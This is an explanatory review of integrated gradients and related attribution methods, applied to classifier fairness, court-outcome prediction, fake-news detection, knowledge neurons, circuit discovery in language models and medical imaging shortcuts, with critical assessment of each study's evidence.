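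The researchers retrained the network with a target of 0 for a list of identity terms, and the two probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144. For a broader test, they put different identity terms into templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" (not toxic) and "You are a moronic ___" (toxic). A fair classifier should make errors at the same rate for every term. The last two columns of the table add up how far each term's error rate is from the overall rate, so 0 is ideal.

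| Training method | Accuracy, Wikipedia | F1, Wikipedia | False-positive gaps, templates | False-negative gaps, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 95.7% | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One symbol in place of all identity terms | 93.9% | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8% | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added after ordinary training | 95.5% | 0.720 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

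F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags. It is more informative than accuracy here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be correct on about 90% of comments.

The penalty removed nearly all of the gaps without lowering accuracy or F1. Replacing every identity term with one symbol removed the gaps completely, because the model could no longer tell the terms apart, but it also sharply lowered F1. The last row shows that a developer can repair a finished model with two more passes through the training data.

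The benefit was much smaller on real comments that contain identity terms. The network wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as toxic, down from 1.1%, and missed toxicity in 5.8%, up from 5.7%. Liu and Avci relied on the templates because the Wikipedia test data has the same skew as the training data and may hide the improvement. But they acknowledge that the templates may contain the biases of the people who wrote them.

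The table does not show another drawback of the repair, which Liu and Avci concede: the network now ignores identity terms even when someone uses one as an insult. In the original network, the words with embeddings closest to that of "gay" were mostly swear words. After training with the penalty, its closest neighbour was the padding symbol, and the network treated the word almost as a blank. A developer must also think of every term in advance, as with any blacklist.

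In a second experiment, Liu and Avci raised the scores of a list of known toxic words toward a target of 1. This clearly improved accuracy when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training data, but the advantage shrank with more data. With very little data, a simple rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either network, so a developer in that position could use the list directly.

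### Does a lower score mean a fairer model?

In Liu and Avci's experiment, low attributions and equal treatment occurred together. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined whether this is generally true in hate-speech detection. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, and prompted three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They left out comments with slurs, because a slur can reasonably have a strong effect on the prediction.

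For their main check, they replaced the identity terms in a comment with those of another group, for example "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then tested whether the comments with the largest changes were also those whose identity terms had high attributions.

Within a single model, attributions often helped identify the predictions that would change most when identity terms were swapped. Among 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions on comments that mention race, swapping the terms moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the larger gradients at those terms, and by 0.09 in the other half. Attributions could therefore help a moderator choose which decisions to review.

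IG did worse for this purpose than the best methods, which were occlusion, which deletes a word and records the change in output, and several gradient methods that measure the overall size of a word's vector of scores. Methods that average the scores across the vector did considerably worse, apparently because they must also get the direction of each word's effect right. IG users usually add the scores instead, which ranks the words in a comment the same way as averaging.

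Lower attributions on identity terms were a poor guide to which models were fairer. Wang and colleagues ranked differently trained or prompted versions of a model by their average attribution on these terms, then compared that ranking with how much each version's predictions changed when the terms were swapped in new comments. No attribution method consistently ranked the versions as well as simply swapping the terms in a few hundred validation comments. For the prompted models, swapping ranked the versions perfectly, and it often needs less computing than the attributions.

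Wang and colleagues also trained models with penalties similar to Liu and Avci's. The penalties consistently narrowed the differences between groups in the share of hateful comments missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. Other measures of fairness improved only in some settings. The researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each measure, so a single model may not show all the gains. They tried IG penalties only for racial bias in BERT because of the computation required.

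After such training, attributions can become a less useful check. When the penalty was based on gradients, IG became worse at identifying the predictions that changed under swaps, while occlusion remained reliable. A developer who has trained a model to have low IG scores therefore needs a different test of whether it is fair.

Even a model that passes the swap test can treat groups unequally. Another remedy in the study trains BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity terms swapped. For race, this reduced the average shift under swaps from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the gap between the share of hateful comments missed about Black people and the share missed about white people grew from 10 to 18 points. Real comments about different groups differ in more than the identity term, so a model can ignore the term and still make more errors for one group. Liu and Avci's templates could not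 reveal this because they hold the rest of the sentence fixed.

### What does a model of court cases rely on?

The same difficulty affects *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026), which trained a transformer on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city to predict what would happen at the next hearing, such as bail, a guilty plea or a jail sentence. Rosen and Culotta intend the model for people who monitor courts and warn against using it to decide cases. Its F1 was 0.57 over 20 possible outcomes, compared with 0.18 for guessing by frequency, although they gave the model the number of outcomes to choose during testing.

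The model receives the clerk's notes from each hearing, the charges, and the defendant's record, race, gender and age. Rosen and Culotta used IG to compare these inputs, then removed some of them and retrained the model to see how much F1 fell. The fourth column below shows each IG score divided by the number of values that represent the input inside the model.

| Input | Values in the model | IG score | IG score per value | Fall in F1 when removed |
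|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's notes | 768 | 110.66 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| Current charges | 192 | 41.97 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Earlier charges | 192 | 18.77 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Outcomes of the previous hearing | 96 | 9.55 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Race, gender and age | 32 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Number of earlier cases | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | not tested |

The notes matter about 30 times as much as demographics, judging by the raw scores. But Rosen and Culotta caution that raw scores depend on how many values represent an input, and the notes have 24 times as many as demographics. The two have similar scores per value. Dividing by size is a crude correction, since an input may get more values because it contains more information, but it shows that the raw ranking establishes little. Rosen and Culotta also standardised the scores within each outcome, which rescales all the inputs together and doesn't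 change their order.

The removal test is better evidence that the notes matter. F1 fell by 0.038 without the notes, more than ten times as much as it fell without demographics. The drop without demographics was smaller than the variation between training runs.

A third check changed one fact about a defendant and held the rest fixed. Changing the number of earlier cases moved the predicted probabilities by 0.32 percentage points on average, changing age by 0.17, and changing race by 0.09. This contradicts the raw IG ranking, in which the number of earlier cases came last of eleven inputs and demographics scored eight times higher. The swaps are not strictly comparable, because a change of race and a change in the number of cases have no common unit. Still, a reader with only the raw scores would have dismissed an input that affects the predictions more than race or age does.

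Rosen and Culotta conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant content than on demographic attributes. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the model makes little direct use of the fields for race, gender and age. A separate language model had already compressed each clerk's note into 768 numbers, and IG scored those numbers rather than the words. The scores therefore can't show whether the useful part of a note was a legal ruling, a name or a pronoun.

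Names and pronouns in the notes may reveal gender and sometimes suggest ethnicity. The notes also record earlier decisions, which may have depended on race. All of this information stays in the notes when the demographic fields are removed or the race field is changed. A stronger test would be to try to predict race from the notes alone, or to change names and pronouns in the text and run the model again. Rosen and Culotta say they did not compare error rates between groups, so their result does not establish that the model performs equally well for every group.

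The most useful finding for court monitors came from comparing the model's predictions with what the court did, which didn't require IG. In one domestic-violence case, the model predicted with 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court issued no such order. The clerk noted that nobody had given the court any information about the victim.

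### Fake news

*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) compared IG with two other attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, on models that separate real from fake news. SHAP estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the text. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring words of an article with padding and measured how far the model's output fell.

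For a convolutional network, IG was best at identifying influential words. Replacing the words it ranked highest with padding lowered the output by 0.29, compared with 0.17 for LIME and 0.13 for SHAP, and on average replacing fewer than five words reversed the decision. IG was also the fastest, at 0.16 seconds per article. For an LSTM, SHAP did best, lowering the output by 0.09, while IG lowered it by 0.01 and took 24 seconds. Siwek and colleagues warn that padding in the middle of an article is unnatural and may distort the behaviour of the LSTM in particular.

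Siwek and colleagues conclude that attributions make such systems more transparent and can reveal artefacts in the data, but they report no artefact found this way and no change to either model. An obvious candidate is Reuters' house style. All the real articles in their dataset come from the news agency, and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged, so a model could score well by recognising that style. The article that illustrates IG in the paper includes the agency's disclaimer that "reuters has not edited the statements". They did not remove such phrases and retrain the models, which would have shown how much the predictions depended on them.

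## Which inner parts of a language model does it single out?

Word attributions show which words a text classifier responds to, but not which of its parts produce the response. To find those parts, researchers have applied the path calculation inside the network. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from the outputs of earlier units. An attention head carries information from one word's position to another's. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task by itself.

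Integrated gradients still needs a baseline when it is applied to components inside the network. One choice is zero, as if the component were switched off. Another is the component's activation on an altered prompt, such as the same sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one. Zero requires no second prompt, but the component may never take that value in normal use. The altered prompt avoids this problem and limits the attribution to effects of the change in the prompt, because a component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero.

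### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the usual baseline for the input and measured how much of the attribution passes through a given neuron. As the input moves from the baseline x′ to its actual value x, the neuron's activation y changes as well. The neuron's conductance is:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ ] dα

Both slopes are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The first measures how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the second how strongly the neuron responds to input feature i. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so completeness still holds.

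As with IG on inputs, a neuron gets credit even if the output has levelled off by the end of the path, because the sum includes earlier points where the output was still rising.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their method of calculating conductance scaled poorly. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved that conductance equals path integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which needs only standard gradient operations. They also found that DeepLIFT was faster and gave strong results, although it lacks conductance's theoretical properties. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) used their version of conductance to look for important neurons in a search-ranking model.

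Dhamdhere and colleagues checked the scores by removing filters from an image classifier. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. The network had 5,484 filters, and removing an average of 3.7 with high conductance was enough to change the predicted class. Removing the top ten filters according to another measure, which ignores how the neuron responds to the input, changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images.

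The product of slope and activation correlated more strongly than conductance with the effect of removing one filter (0.92 compared with 0.79). Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test favours the product because removing a single filter is much like measuring a local slope. They therefore ran a second test, in which they trained simple classifiers on only the filters that each method ranked highest. With five filters, the classifiers were 69% accurate for conductance and 57% for the product. With twenty, they were 88% and 84% accurate.

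They also studied a small convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Almost all of its 256 filters contributed to one sentiment only. Three filters had high conductance for the words "not good", and the researchers searched about 4,000 sentences for others that gave these filters high conductance. Many of the sentences contained a negation or a weakening phrase, though some were stray errors. Filters found the same way for "not bad" were more consistent. The researchers conclude that the network understands negation, but their search shows only that some filters respond to it. A stronger test would remove those filters and check whether the model misclassifies negated sentences.

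### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons that BERT uses to recall facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and examined its feed-forward blocks, which process each word's position separately. Earlier researchers had compared these blocks to a memory in which each neuron detects a pattern and adds a stored vector to the block's output, scaled by the neuron's activation.

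For each neuron, Dai and colleagues raised the activation from 0 to its normal value w̄ and added up the slopes of P, the probability of the correct answer:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w ] dα

They approximated the integral with 20 steps. A high-scoring neuron might respond to a prompt's grammar or wording rather than to the fact, so they repeated the calculation on several paraphrases, about nine per relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that appeared for most of the paraphrases, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until each fact had two to five neurons on average. The final average was 4.1, out of about 37,000 neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared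 almost none.

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose neurons for each fact. Setting these neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose the most active neurons instead, setting them to 0 lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

The way the neurons were selected partly explains the drop after setting them to 0. The formula varies one neuron's activation and leaves the prompt unchanged, so the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the loss in probability from switching that neuron off. The selection therefore favours neurons whose removal is already known to lower the probability. The doubling experiment is better evidence because the formula does not cover activations above w̄.

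Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on sentences from the web. It averaged 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 when it contained only the first. But they blanked out the answer in the first group of sentences and random words in the second. A neuron that responds whenever a city's name belongs in the blank could produce the same gap without storing anything about Ireland.

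They then tried to change what the model recalled by editing the vectors that the chosen neurons add to the output. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each vector and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. This control is weak because a neuron that is nearly inactive on the prompt passes on almost none of its vector, so editing the vector has little effect. Highly active neurons would have been a fairer comparison.

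### Do these neurons store facts?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "those" before a plural noun and "this" or "that" before a singular one. The same neuron appeared for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun. Another appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and the search narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it did facts.

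Setting the plural neuron to 0 made plural words less likely, including words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

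Despite these shifts in probability, removing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural forms. Niu and colleagues also cite a 2023 evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended fact in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use and that the rest of the network determines the final output.

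The two sets of results are compatible. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60, a 29% drop leaves it at about 0.43, which may still be higher than any other answer. Dai and colleagues found that the neurons influence the answer. Claiming that four neurons store a fact would also require evidence that removing them usually makes the model lose the fact, and the critique shows that this often doesn't happen. Niu and colleagues recommend studying whole circuits instead of neurons in one kind of block.

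### Scoring connections

Activation patching is the direct way to find a circuit. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces what one connection carries with what it carries on an altered prompt, and records how the output changes. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so testing each one takes tens of thousands of runs for a single pair of prompts.

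Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once from a single gradient computation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with IG to make EAP-IG. For the prompts "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for "are" and "is", the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every component, z on the first prompt and z′ on the second.
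2. Blend the word embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions and run the model on each blend.
3. For each blend, compute how the loss would change with the input of every component. The loss here is the model's preference for "are" over "is", with the sign reversed.
4. Average these gradients over the blends.
5. Score the connection from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output, z′ᵤ − zᵤ, by the average gradient at v.

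EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, and the model computes its internal activations from the blend. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5 steps, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than plain EAP.

A single gradient can miss an important connection for the reason that saturation defeats plain gradients on inputs. Suppose component u outputs 3 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the model's preference for "are" equals this output, capped at 1. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers the preference from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. If u's output changes in proportion to the blend, the estimates are:

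| Method | Outputs of u at which it measures the slope | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two prompts | 0, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

EAP finds no effect because the preference has already reached its cap of 3. EAP-IG underestimates the effect, but its score is large enough for the connection to enter the circuit.

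To build the circuit, Hanna and colleagues start at the model's output and repeatedly add the connection with the largest score, positive or negative, that leads into a component already in the circuit. They then test it by running the model on the original prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries its activation from the altered prompt. The result is a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

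Here c is the preference in this test, and b and b′ are the whole model's preferences on the original and altered prompts. In the toy example, a circuit scores 1 if it contains the connection and 0 if it doesn't.

### How faithful are the circuits?

Hanna and colleagues tried the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, aiming to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its connections.

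| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | After a sentence in which John gives Mary milk, predict "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6; activation patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender stereotypes | "The nurse said that", then "she" | EAP and EAP-IG exceed 0.8 but trail patching in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| Later year | A war that began in 1741 ended in 17__ | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits |
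| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of", then "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet", then "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 connections; EAP-IG's do not |
| Category | "diamonds, and other", then "gems" | With 2,000 connections, a version of EAP-IG reaches 1 and EAP about half |

EAP failed on verb agreement because it gave too low a score to one connection the model needs for this task, the link between the word embeddings and the first feed-forward block. Without that link, many of the heads EAP selected had no input inside the circuit, so the researchers had to discard them. This left nothing in the circuits at 100 and 200 connections.

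The version of EAP-IG that succeeded on categories measures how much all of the model's predictions differ from the original ones, instead of comparing chosen words. Plain EAP can't use this measure because it takes its gradient at the original prompt, where the difference is at its minimum of 0 and the slope is also 0. EAP-IG gets non-zero slopes from the blended prompts. But Hanna and colleagues warn that the circuit found this way, which did better than those from activation patching, may have left out components that make the model worse at the task.

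Averaging the gradients at just the two original prompts, without any blends, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement, with two gradient computations instead of five. Most of the improvement over EAP seems to come from including the altered prompt, with the blends adding little on these tasks. Five steps would be too few to divide the output accurately among the inputs, but choosing a circuit only requires ranking the connections well enough. EAP-IG's errors in estimating the effect of patching were nearly as large as EAP's, but its scores correlated better with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task. It also ranked the most important connections more accurately than EAP did, though not the full list.

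Earlier studies had judged such methods by comparing their circuits with ones that researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead. On the task of naming the recipient, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of 0. Hanna and colleagues also repeated the six tasks on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion), and EAP-IG again did at least as well as EAP. These models are also small and old by current standards, and short prompts with one-word answers leave out most of what people now use language models for.

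### From neurons to sparse features

A circuit can be faithful and still hard to understand, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced these units with the output of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers call these patterns features too, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

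Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Unlike EAP-IG, their version of IG interpolates the activations, in ten steps from the value on one prompt to the value on the other. If there is only one prompt, the baseline is 0. This takes more computation because the program handles each layer separately, so the work grows with both the number of steps and the number of layers. A single gradient was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first feed-forward block and other early parts of the network. IG was much more accurate there, so they used it throughout.

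For verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison favors the features because the nodes include error terms, which contain everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and one error term can hold far more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model.

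One circuit, with 86 nodes, was small enough to read in full. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the inserted clause, and a final group promotes the matching verb form. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

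Marks and colleagues used such a circuit to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They trained it on short biographies to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone. They used IG to find a circuit of 67 features behind its predictions, then looked at the texts in which each feature was most active. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including those that promote female-associated language, and set these features to 0.

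They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column below shows how well the classifier's output predicts gender, where 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
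| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed with the help of balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the repaired classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The attribution penalties for toxicity classifiers required a list of words in advance, whereas this repair only required the researchers to recognise an unwanted feature when they saw it. But they had built the shortcut into the data, so they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give the 67 features to people who had not been told that the shortcut was gender.

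The weaker result for neurons shows that the autoencoder's features mattered. The table does not isolate IG's contribution, because no row replaces it with a single gradient. Features in the early layers, where the single gradient was inaccurate, would be most likely to change.

Marks and colleagues also automated the search and produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that a program had found by grouping similar texts. In one group, the model continued sequences, for example by following A3 with A4. Its circuit combined features for counting upwards with features that recognise a repeated pattern, so more than one mechanism produced what looked like one behaviour. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such circuits an open problem.

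### How does it compare with other methods?

Researchers had tested each new method on their own choice of tasks, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its tasks are naming the recipient, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B (8 billion parameters).

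The benchmark tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, plots faithfulness against size, and computes two areas. The area under the curve rewards finding components that help the model with the task. The area between the curve and 1 penalises circuits that do either worse or better than the full model, so it also rewards finding components that hold the model back. Both areas give much more weight to large circuits, because those with more than half of the connections take up half of the plot's width and those with under 1% take up a hundredth. A method that is better only at the small sizes people can read would score only slightly higher.

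Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for naming the recipient, so they can count how many of the correct connections a method finds.

Attribution methods such as EAP-IG did best at finding circuits, along with mask optimisation, which uses training to learn which connections the model can do without. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, the most effective additions were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. Both can be applied to IG scores, so they can improve IG as well as serve as alternatives to it.

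*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists patching with attributions among the ways researchers now use attributions to improve and control models. It also warns that known flaws in attributions can make the procedures that rely on them fail. In a repair like the one above, for example, a misleading score would lead someone to remove the wrong part of the model.

The case for replacing neurons with sparse features has weakened. A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a specific concept inside a model's activations, and Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons on it. This is consistent with the biography experiment, where the features were useful because people could read them. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes the finding that neuron circuits must be large.

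## What do medical models rely on in images, signals and records?

Developers of medical models want to know whether a model responds to signs of disease or to something else that tends to accompany the diagnosis. A model that relies on the quirks of one hospital's scanner can look accurate until another hospital uses it. IG and its variants have helped expose such shortcuts, most convincingly in X-ray models for COVID-19, where researchers followed up the heatmaps with other tests. Without such tests, researchers can easily read a heatmap as confirming what they expected.

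### Lesions in the retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades the severity of this damage from photographs. They showed the result for one photograph, with a black image as the baseline. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that matched visible lesions. Scores were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

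If the lesions were haemorrhages, which are dark, the negative scores could also mean that the network relied on their interiors. With a black baseline, pixels can only get brighter along the path, so a negative score means that brightening the pixel lowered the output on average. Brightening the interior of a haemorrhage would make it look more like healthy retina, which could lower the output. Changing the interior while leaving the edge intact would help to decide between the two explanations.

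A larger study asked whether a network follows the rules that doctors use. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, trained MobileNet, a small image classifier, on 35,126 photographs from a public collection called Kaggle EyePACS. The network assigns one of five grades:

- None: no abnormalities.
- Mild: only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels.
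- Moderate: also haemorrhages or exudates (deposits on the retina), but no signs of severe disease.
- Severe: more than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or certain changes to the veins and small vessels.
- Proliferative: new, abnormal blood vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina.

The network was 82.9% accurate on test photographs from the same collection, but 74% of those photographs show no retinopathy, so answering "no retinopathy" every time would have been 74% accurate. On 103 photographs from an Indian eye clinic, the network's accuracy fell to 49.5%, and it classified none of the five mild cases correctly.

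Biswas and colleagues compared the heatmaps with lesion outlines drawn by people. They kept the 3% of pixels with the highest IG scores and counted a hit if any of them lay inside a lesion. For comparison, they kept the top 10% of pixels from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. The table combines their counts for 616 photographs of moderate, severe and proliferative disease, 333 of which the network graded correctly.

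| Lesion type | IG, correct grade | IG, wrong grade | Grad-CAM, correct grade | Grad-CAM, wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 92% | 80% | 79% | 67% |
| Haemorrhages within the retina | 92% | 69% | 87% | 67% |
| Hard exudates | 65% | 47% | 57% | 38% |
| Soft exudates | 41% | 34% | 34% | 28% |

These are percentages of all the photographs, including those without the lesion, because Biswas and colleagues do not report how many photographs contain each type. The 41% for soft exudates could mean that the heatmaps missed many of them or that most eyes had none. The higher rates for correctly graded photographs are also hard to interpret, because those photographs may contain more lesions.

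New blood vessels are a defining sign of proliferative disease. Of the 65 photographs with that grade, the network graded 21 correctly, and the IG heatmap touched new vessels in 14 of those. It also touched new vessels in 13 of the 44 photographs that the network misgraded. This is consistent with the network using new vessels when it detects them, but the vessels may also have been absent or harder to see in the misgraded photographs.

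### How many hits would chance produce?

A heatmap with no information about the lesions could still score well on this measure. If the top 3% of pixels were scattered at random, a lesion of n pixels would contain at least one of them, and so count as a hit, with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ. For a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, this is about 95%, even though such a lesion covers only 0.02% of the 672 by 672 pixels that the network receives.

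Real heatmaps are less scattered than this because neighbouring pixels often have similar scores, so they are less likely to hit any one lesion by accident. But a diseased eye often has many lesions, and a single hit on any of them counts. Scatter may also explain why IG had more hits than Grad-CAM with less than a third as many pixels, because IG spreads its pixels over much of the image while Grad-CAM marks a few compact areas.

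The optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, is a useful control in this study because every eye has one and the grading rules do not mention it. IG hit the disc in all 103 photographs from the Indian clinic. Biswas and colleagues infer that the disc influences the network's decisions. It may, but IG would hit such a large structure almost every time even if the network ignored it.

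Biswas and colleagues used outlines drawn by other neural networks for the same photographs, and the results were worse. Measured against these outlines, IG highlighted haemorrhages in 29 of the 34 healthy eyes, which should have none. When the researchers inspected the same heatmaps themselves, they recorded no highlighted haemorrhages in healthy eyes. The networks had apparently outlined lesions that did not exist.

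A fairer measure would compare the share of top pixels inside the lesions with the share of the retina that the lesions cover. Another option would be to move each outline to a random place on the retina and count the hits again. Neither would show whether the network follows the rule for severe disease, which requires counting haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina. A heatmap shows which places mattered, so a network that counted haemorrhages could produce much the same heatmap as one that responded to the largest.

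Most of the photographs from the Indian clinic had spots in the same positions, probably from dust or smudges on the camera lens, and the IG heatmaps highlighted them in every grade except mild. The network may have treated the spots as lesions. It is unlikely to have learned them as a shortcut, because it was trained on photographs from other cameras. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the spots contributed to the poor accuracy. This would be easy to test by retouching them and grading the photographs again.

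### When the heatmap misses the lesion

If a heatmap marks the optic disc but leaves out a haemorrhage, either the model or the heatmap may be at fault, as with the leaf in the butterfly photograph from 2017. Painting over the haemorrhage with the colour of the surrounding retina can help show which. If the grade drops, the model was using the haemorrhage and the heatmap was wrong. If the grade stays the same, the result is less clear, because an eye with thirty haemorrhages may get the same grade with twenty-nine. The painted patch can also change the output just because it looks unnatural, so painting over a patch of healthy retina of the same size would provide a control.

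Lesion outlines may be an unsuitable standard for judging attribution maps. In one of Biswas and colleagues' examples, the Grad-CAM areas and the lesions overlapped by only 0.5% for one lesion type and 1.9% for the other (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either). They expected this, since a network can assign a grade without using every lesion or all of a lesion. If the network in the 2017 demonstration did use the edges of lesions, a faithful map of it would also score badly against filled-in outlines.

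Changing the attribution method can improve the overlap for the same model. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes a variant of IG called expressive gradients, which adds attributions from deeper layers to those for the pixels. On a network for age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, it highlighted the regions of interest better than plain IG. This makes the map more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

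### X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network to investigate what it had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). They used DenseNet-121, an image classifier that several of the earlier groups had chosen.

The weakness was in how those groups had collected their data. DeGrave and colleagues followed the usual method, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of a label, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. They also built a second dataset, with both kinds of X-ray from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

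The network did very well on new X-rays from the sources it had trained on, but it lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own sources and poorly on the others. Simpler models did not close the gap. It also remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which ruled out normal-looking lungs in infected patients as the explanation.

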